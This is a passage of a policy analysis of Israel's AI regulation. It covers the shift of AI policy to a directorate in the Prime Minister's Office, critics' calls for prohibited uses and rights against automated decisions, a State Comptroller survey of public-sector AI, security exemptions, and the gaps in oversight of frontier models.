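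The ministry eventually set up most of the bodies in the policy. The coordination centre now operates as the Government Center for AI Regulation and Policy, and The Jerusalem Post reports that it issued a public call for members of an expert forum. The forum has 40 members from academia, industry and civil society, according to the University of Haifa's *New Position* notice, and advises on regulation, national strategy, ethics and the use of AI in the public sector. It largely matches the public forum the ministry had planned, but the centre selects members for their expertise, so other people have no direct part in it.

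The regulators' forum held its second meeting in July 2025, nineteen months after the policy's adoption. The Jerusalem Post reported that more than 150 officials, lawyers and industry leaders took part. A meeting of that size can spread knowledge but is poorly suited to settling a dispute between two regulators about the same law. It is unclear whether regulators have finished mapping AI uses, which the ministry wanted them to do immediately.

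At the July meeting, the innovation ministry announced a NIS 1 million fund for regulatory sandboxes. Ministries and regulators can propose trials, and successful proposals receive money and legal and technical help. The innovation ministry supervises the fund with the Innovation Authority, the Regulatory Authority and the finance and justice ministries. The sum is small. In the same month, the government offered NIS 40 million for AI projects in public services, according to Rita Golstein-Galperin's *Implementing AI in the Israeli Public Service from a Comparative Perspective* (Israel Democracy Institute, 2025). The fund also cannot give regulators the power to waive legal duties, which required a change in the law in the case of autonomous vehicles.

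### Who now leads on regulation

On 21 September 2025 the government adopted Decision 3375, which set up an AI headquarters in the Prime Minister's Office. English-language sources usually call it the National AI Directorate. Several bodies, including the National Security Council, had opposed the idea, and some officials feared it would add an unnecessary layer, according to Calcalist's *Prime Minister's Office pushes for AI control*.

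The decision overturned the innovation minister's mandate under Decision 212, as Calcalist's *Netanyahu's office takes direct control of Israel's AI policy* reported. It also moved the post of head of the ministry's AI division to the Prime Minister's Office. This was probably the post the government had exempted from a tender in December 2023. The directorate received 20 posts and about NIS 120 million through the end of 2026. Its 2026 budget later reached NIS 3 billion, with computer processors as the largest expense, according to Globes' *Israel AI Directorate unveils modest national plan*.

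The directorate is to help ministries with regulatory questions, but it is not the national regulator that Gil and Mimran wanted. The government asked the directorate's head to examine whether its powers need legislation. The Nagel Committee had considered a legal basis essential for the directorate's long-term success. Golstein-Galperin warned that such legislation might never follow, citing the National Economic Council, set up by government decision in 2006, which still has no law defining its status. Even so, the directorate may have more influence than the ministry's centre because its head reports directly to the prime minister.

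The Prime Minister's Office therefore leads on national AI policy, including regulation, while each regulator still decides the rules for its own field. It is unclear whether the coordination centre remains in the innovation ministry or how it shares its work with the directorate, and the two could easily overlap. In August 2026 Globes reported that the directorate and the Innovation Authority were pursuing separate quantum computers, which had left potential suppliers unsure who was in charge. That dispute concerned procurement, but it suggests that moving AI policy to the Prime Minister's Office has not solved the coordination problem.

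The government has approved several AI plans since the Comptroller's report, but probably not the 2023 principles. It approved the directorate's preliminary work plan in May 2026 and a broad national plan in June. According to JNS's *Israel approves national AI plan to become technology powerhouse*, the June decision covers infrastructure, research, skilled workers, the labour market, public services and international cooperation. Regulation, which had its own heading in the Israel Innovation Authority's *AI National Program* (2025), is not on the list. Press accounts of the plans mention neither the principles nor a general AI bill, although individual members of the Knesset may have proposed one.

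Responsibility for AI could also change again. The Jerusalem Post reported that a general election was due by 27 October 2026, and Globes warned in August that the next government might not keep the directorate in its present form.

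## What critics said was missing: rights, government use and advanced AI

Critics also objected that the 2022 draft had no list of prohibited uses and no enforceable rights for people affected by automated decisions. The ministry added neither to the 2023 policy.

### Prohibited uses

In their opinion on the draft, Shwartz Altshuler and colleagues argued that a government that regulates by risk must also decide which risks are too high to accept. They said a use of AI could be banned because it severely damages people's rights or because it depends on technology that is not ready, such as systems that claim to recognise emotions. The British information commissioner had warned about such systems two months earlier. A ban could be temporary, lasting until the risks became clearer.

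The researchers doubted that ethical principles could replace such bans. A shop owner cannot tell from a principle of reliability or equality whether cameras may analyse customers' moods. The researchers singled out two of the bans that the European Commission had proposed in 2021 and that they wanted Israel to adopt. One was on social scoring, in which public authorities, or companies working for them, rate how trustworthy people are. The other was on real-time biometric identification for law enforcement, for example by cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a police list.

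The researchers would allow exceptions only for national security, not for ordinary criminal investigations, and only if security agencies used the systems proportionately and where necessary. This was stricter than the Commission's proposal, which let police use real-time identification to look for missing children or suspects in serious crimes.

The researchers also wrote that outright bans were already an integral part of AI regulation in many countries. That was an overstatement in December 2022. The EU's rules were still a proposal, and the American bill they cited, which would have stopped federal agencies from using most biometric systems, never passed. Their claim is stronger now that the EU's bans are in force.

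Both of their main examples involve public authorities, which the Israeli policy does not cover. In the commentary on the draft, Cahane gave a reason for including them anyway: private companies may develop such systems and public authorities may later deploy them. Israel already has such an industry. As Shwartz Altshuler and colleagues noted, Israeli companies are leaders in offensive cyber tools, and in 2019 a United Nations special rapporteur called for a temporary halt to the trade in and use of these tools. To meet Cahane's concern, a ban would have to cover development and sale as well as use.

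### Rights for people subject to automated decisions

The institute's researchers wanted the law to protect people when algorithms make decisions about them. They thought people should know when they are dealing with a chatbot and should have rights to transparency, with remedies if a company violates those rights. Where a system can seriously affect someone's life, they wanted a human either to approve its decision in advance or to hear a challenge afterwards. Cahane also wanted a future AI law to give rights to people subject to automated decisions.

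The 2023 policy meets part of this demand, since its transparency principle calls for notice and an explanation in "appropriate cases". But the English summary mentions no right to challenge a decision and no remedy for someone who receives no notice. For example, under the principles, an employer that rejects a job applicant because of an automated video interview should probably tell the applicant that AI was involved. If the employer does not, the policy gives the applicant no claim and nobody to ask for a second opinion.

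The ministry cites the value of automation as a reason not to require human involvement. This is a good reason not to have an employee check every decision, but a weaker reason to refuse appeals, because staff would need to review only the decisions that people contest.

Shwartz Altshuler and colleagues also objected that the draft described protecting rights and promoting innovation mainly as competing aims. They thought clear legal duties could help innovators by showing them which products to avoid. They wanted the Ministry of Justice to lead the legislation because the innovation ministry exists to promote industry. The innovation ministry came closer to their view of innovation in the 2023 policy, but it did not conclude that Israel needs binding rights.

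### The lesson of social media

In their response to the 2022 draft, Gil and Mimran made two exceptions to soft regulation, one for immediate effects on human rights and one for harms that later rules could hardly undo. They based both on a concern about accountability, warning of a "democratic deficit" in which companies have great influence over people's lives without enough legal liability towards them.

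Gil and Mimran's test case was how social media platforms filter posts. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, which gave platforms their early immunity, also lets them remove posts without liability. The platforms later built algorithms that do much of this filtering, and so came to shape what billions of people can say and see. Gil and Mimran argued that the companies' incentives led them to spread harmful content and to remove legitimate posts without a fair process.

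Gil and Mimran saw signs that the immunity might shrink. Texas had barred large platforms from removing posts for the political views they expressed, and the US Supreme Court was about to hear *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about content supporting the Islamic State. Neither development removed the immunity. In 2023 the court decided *Gonzalez* without ruling on Section 230, and in 2024 it sent the dispute over the Texas law back to the lower courts. These outcomes support their view that early choices are hard to reverse.

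The comparison with Israeli AI policy is also weaker because Congress gave platforms a special immunity, while the Israeli policy gives AI companies none. Israeli courts can still apply ordinary law to them, as Gil and Mimran's own examples show. Courts had held search engines liable in defamation cases for autocomplete suggestions. In *Savir v. Bar Noy*, the court held that a search engine must act against an erroneous result if the publisher refuses to remove the false material.

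Gil and Mimran also quoted a well-known observation that a technology's social effects are hard to predict early on, and that the technology is hard to control by the time they become clear. The difficulty of prediction supports the ministry, since early rules may address the wrong problem. Their case for binding rules is therefore strongest for systems that already affect people's rights, where the harm is easier to identify. For these systems, they proposed that regulators consider an accountability tool sooner, but did not say what duties or penalties it should include.

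### Existing law as a reply

The ministry replies to demands for new rights that existing law already covers much of what AI does. Besides the general laws the ministry lists, Israeli statutes ban discrimination in employment and in the sale of goods and services. In the 2023 policy, however, the ministry also described what these laws leave unsettled. Liability law assumes that a person acted, so it may be unclear who must pay when an AI system causes harm that was hard to foresee. Privacy law is decades old, and it is uncertain how far developers may train systems on personal data that people gave for another purpose.

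Privacy law has changed the most since the policy appeared. In August 2024 the Knesset passed Amendment 13 to the Protection of Privacy Law, which took effect a year later. The amendment allows the Privacy Protection Authority to impose large fines and requires some organisations to appoint a data protection officer. A company that uses personal data in an AI system therefore has binding duties, regardless of what the AI policy recommends.

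The authority's draft guidelines of spring 2025 extend this protection. According to a client note by Ravia and Hammer, the authority holds that privacy law applies at every stage of an AI system's development and use, and to information that AI generates. If a system infers from a customer's purchases that the customer is ill, the company may have to treat that guess as personal information. EBN, another Israeli law firm, reports that the authority expects opt-in consent when a use of people's data is complex or goes beyond what they could reasonably anticipate.

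These duties meet much of the critics' demand for disclosure and consent but do less for someone who wants to contest a decision. For profiling and automated decisions, Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making*, a guide last reviewed in January 2025, lists information and transparency duties and special rules for direct-mailing databases. Amendment 13 did not add an equivalent of Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects and in many cases lets people ask for human review.

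A rejected borrower in Israel can ask to see the lender's data and correct a wrong income figure. If the figure is right but the system treats the borrower's neighbourhood as a sign of risk, privacy law gives no clear right to have a person review the decision. Discrimination law may help if the neighbourhood stands in for ethnic origin, a risk the ministry mentions, but the borrower would first have to find out how the system works.

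Israel accepted part of the critics' case when it signed the Council of Europe's treaty on AI in September 2024. The treaty, which Gil and Mimran had cited while it was being negotiated, calls for accessible and effective remedies when AI systems violate human rights. Signing it does not create new rights in Israeli courts. That would require ratification and probably legislation.

### The exclusion of government use

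The Israel Tech Policy Institute listed the omission of government use among its concerns about the 2023 policy, because public-sector AI may have far-reaching consequences. It also noted that a government committee was working on the separate policy for public bodies.

Shwartz Altshuler and colleagues had given four reasons against separating the two sectors in their opinion on the 2022 draft:

1. Public bodies already buy, develop and use AI, including in areas such as social benefits, taxation, law enforcement and court proceedings, where mistakes can seriously affect people's lives.
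2. Private systems also create public problems, such as bias and loss of privacy. Even ordinary software errors are hard to trace if the system is not transparent.
3. AI can injure people and damage property, so the state has to design rules for it in advance, which is itself a public activity.
4. The two sectors influence each other. Government tenders set standards that suppliers then use elsewhere, and products from the private market find their way into public offices.

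The first and fourth reasons are the most persuasive. A tax authority can do more damage with a faulty system than most companies can, and people cannot switch to a competitor. A supplier that sells the same product to a bank and a ministry may also face extra work or contradictory demands under two sets of rules. The second and third reasons justify regulating private AI but do not show that one policy must cover both sectors. A separate government policy could resolve most of the objection if it appeared soon and used compatible standards.

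It is unclear whether the government has published such a policy. In December 2024, Shwartz Altshuler produced a guide and questionnaire for public authorities that adopt new technologies, but these come from a research institute and do not bind officials.

### The State Comptroller's survey

The best evidence on government use comes from the State Comptroller's survey *המוכנות לאימוץ והטמעה של בינה מלאכותית בגופים הציבוריים בישראל* ("Readiness to adopt and implement AI in Israel's public bodies"), published in June 2026. Seventy bodies, including ministries, hospitals, health funds and large cities, described their situation as of December 2025.

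Only 18 per cent of the bodies had adopted their own AI strategy or policy, although another 56 per cent were preparing one. About a third had no internal rules on using AI tools. Forty-seven bodies reported 144 projects, of which 68 per cent were still in development or pilots. The true number is probably higher, because the Comptroller let each body list at most five projects and 15 bodies listed five.

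The Comptroller also reported that 86 per cent of the bodies said they had no systems in which AI makes decisions. The remaining 14 per cent amount to about nine bodies, which the Comptroller does not name. A single system at a large agency could affect more people than dozens of small pilots. The figure also gives little information about systems that recommend a decision for an official to approve. If officials nearly always accept the recommendation, the effect on the public may be much the same as if AI made the decision.

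Two other results relate more directly to the critics' concerns. Of the bodies that answered a question about chatbots and similar systems, 39 per cent said they did not tell users in advance that they were communicating with one. The 2023 policy recommends that companies give this notice, but it does not apply to these bodies. When the Comptroller asked about the main risks of AI, 74 per cent of the bodies named information security, while only 7 to 12 per cent mentioned problems with transparency, fairness or public trust.

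None of this shows that government AI has violated anyone's rights, because the bodies reported on themselves and the published questions do not cover complaints, wrong decisions or successful appeals. But the survey suggests that many public bodies would not notice such harm, since few regard unfair decisions as a major risk and about 40 per cent do not systematically measure the effects of their projects. In answers to an open question, bodies also complained that the government had no uniform AI policy, so if the separate policy existed by then, it had not reached all of them.

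According to The Jerusalem Post, State Comptroller Matanyahu Englman called for a national master plan and warned that missing budgets and infrastructure were delaying better public services. He also stressed individual rights. Researchers at the Israel Democracy Institute were more worried about how officials might use AI. Both concerns are reasons for common rules across the public sector. EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), which Englman's office led across 12 countries, found that governments' ethical commitments often remain general principles that nobody can test. It recommended defining who is accountable and checking systems before deployment.

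Few civil rights groups or trade unions appear to have published responses to the AI policy itself, so most of the debate about rights has come from researchers and lawyers.

### Security exemptions

Civil rights groups have been more active on government surveillance, which is also the context for the Israel Democracy Institute's warning about security exemptions. Shwartz Altshuler and colleagues pointed out that Israeli privacy and cybersecurity law tends to exempt security agencies or hold them to looser rules. They feared that an AI law would do the same and that surveillance tools would then spread from security work into civilian life.

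Their example was the Covid-19 pandemic, when the government authorised the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, to use counter-terrorism technology to trace people who had been near someone with the virus. The Association for Civil Rights in Israel challenged the practice, and in March 2021 the High Court of Justice limited it. The researchers also thought officials had been tempted to use AI to score citizens' risk of infection, citing a March 2020 news report that the health ministry had worked on such a system with NSO, an Israeli spyware company.

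The example shows that a government can use security tools for a civilian purpose in an emergency. It also reveals a problem with the researchers' proposal to exempt security agencies from the bans on national security grounds. The Shin Bet is a security agency, so requiring such an agency to operate the system would not have prevented its use in the pandemic. The exemption's scope would depend largely on how narrowly the law defines national security and on who checks whether a use qualifies. The researchers warned against stretching the term but did not propose a supervisory body. Since the 2023 policy does not cover the state, their warning applies mainly to any future legislation.

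### General-purpose and frontier AI

Little of the published criticism of the policy concerns the most capable models. Gil and Mimran came closest when they warned that general-purpose AI could fall between the sectoral regulators. The same chatbot might answer a patient's question about a drug, draft a contract for a small business and help a pupil with homework. The health ministry could supervise a medical product built on the chatbot's underlying model, but no sectoral regulator is responsible for the model itself. If a fault in the model affected all three users, each regulator might see only part of the problem.

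The warning needs some qualification because the privacy and consumer authorities cover the whole economy and can act on misuse of data or misleading claims. The gap is wider for dangers outside their remit, such as a model that helps someone plan a biological attack. The EU AI Act addresses these dangers by placing duties directly on companies that provide general-purpose models, with additional duties for the most capable models.

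The 2023 policy uses "safety" in a narrower sense. The ministry discusses technical faults and deliberate tampering with a system or its training data. It expects developers to have their own reasons to prevent both, but accepts that regulators may sometimes need to intervene. A model that works as intended can also be dangerous if a user wants to cause harm. The ministry promised future work on foundation models and frontier AI that could have covered such cases, but it is unclear whether the ministry completed it. The related document the ministry mentioned in 2023, a legal opinion on large models, concerned intellectual property.

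The Israel Innovation Authority's 2026 draft strategy argues that Israel should not compete in building the largest AI models. This is one possible reason to give frontier AI less attention, since Israel would have less need for rules on how to train such models. But Israelis would still face risks from models that companies build elsewhere, and a country that depends on foreign models has less control over how their developers test them.

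Israel could still set conditions for using or selling such models. In their 2022 opinion, Shwartz Altshuler and colleagues asked whether Israel should allow a product trained on data from China's social scoring programmes. They compared this with using, in an Israeli criminal case, intelligence that a foreign state obtained through torture. Their example concerned the origin of data, but a government could also ask foreign suppliers for safety tests or reports of serious incidents.

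International standards are another route, and the 2023 policy recommends that Israel help write them. ALTER (2026), an Israeli organisation that works on AI policy and catastrophic risks, reports that it contributed to an international standard on generative AI so that the standard would explicitly include loss of control and bioterrorism. It also worked on a standard explaining that human oversight requires more than assigning someone to watch a system in name only. Such standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. ALTER's update does not discuss the 2023 policy, but it describes talks in Israel about changing the country's rules on biological risks, partly because of AI. Much of that work is on hold because of the war.
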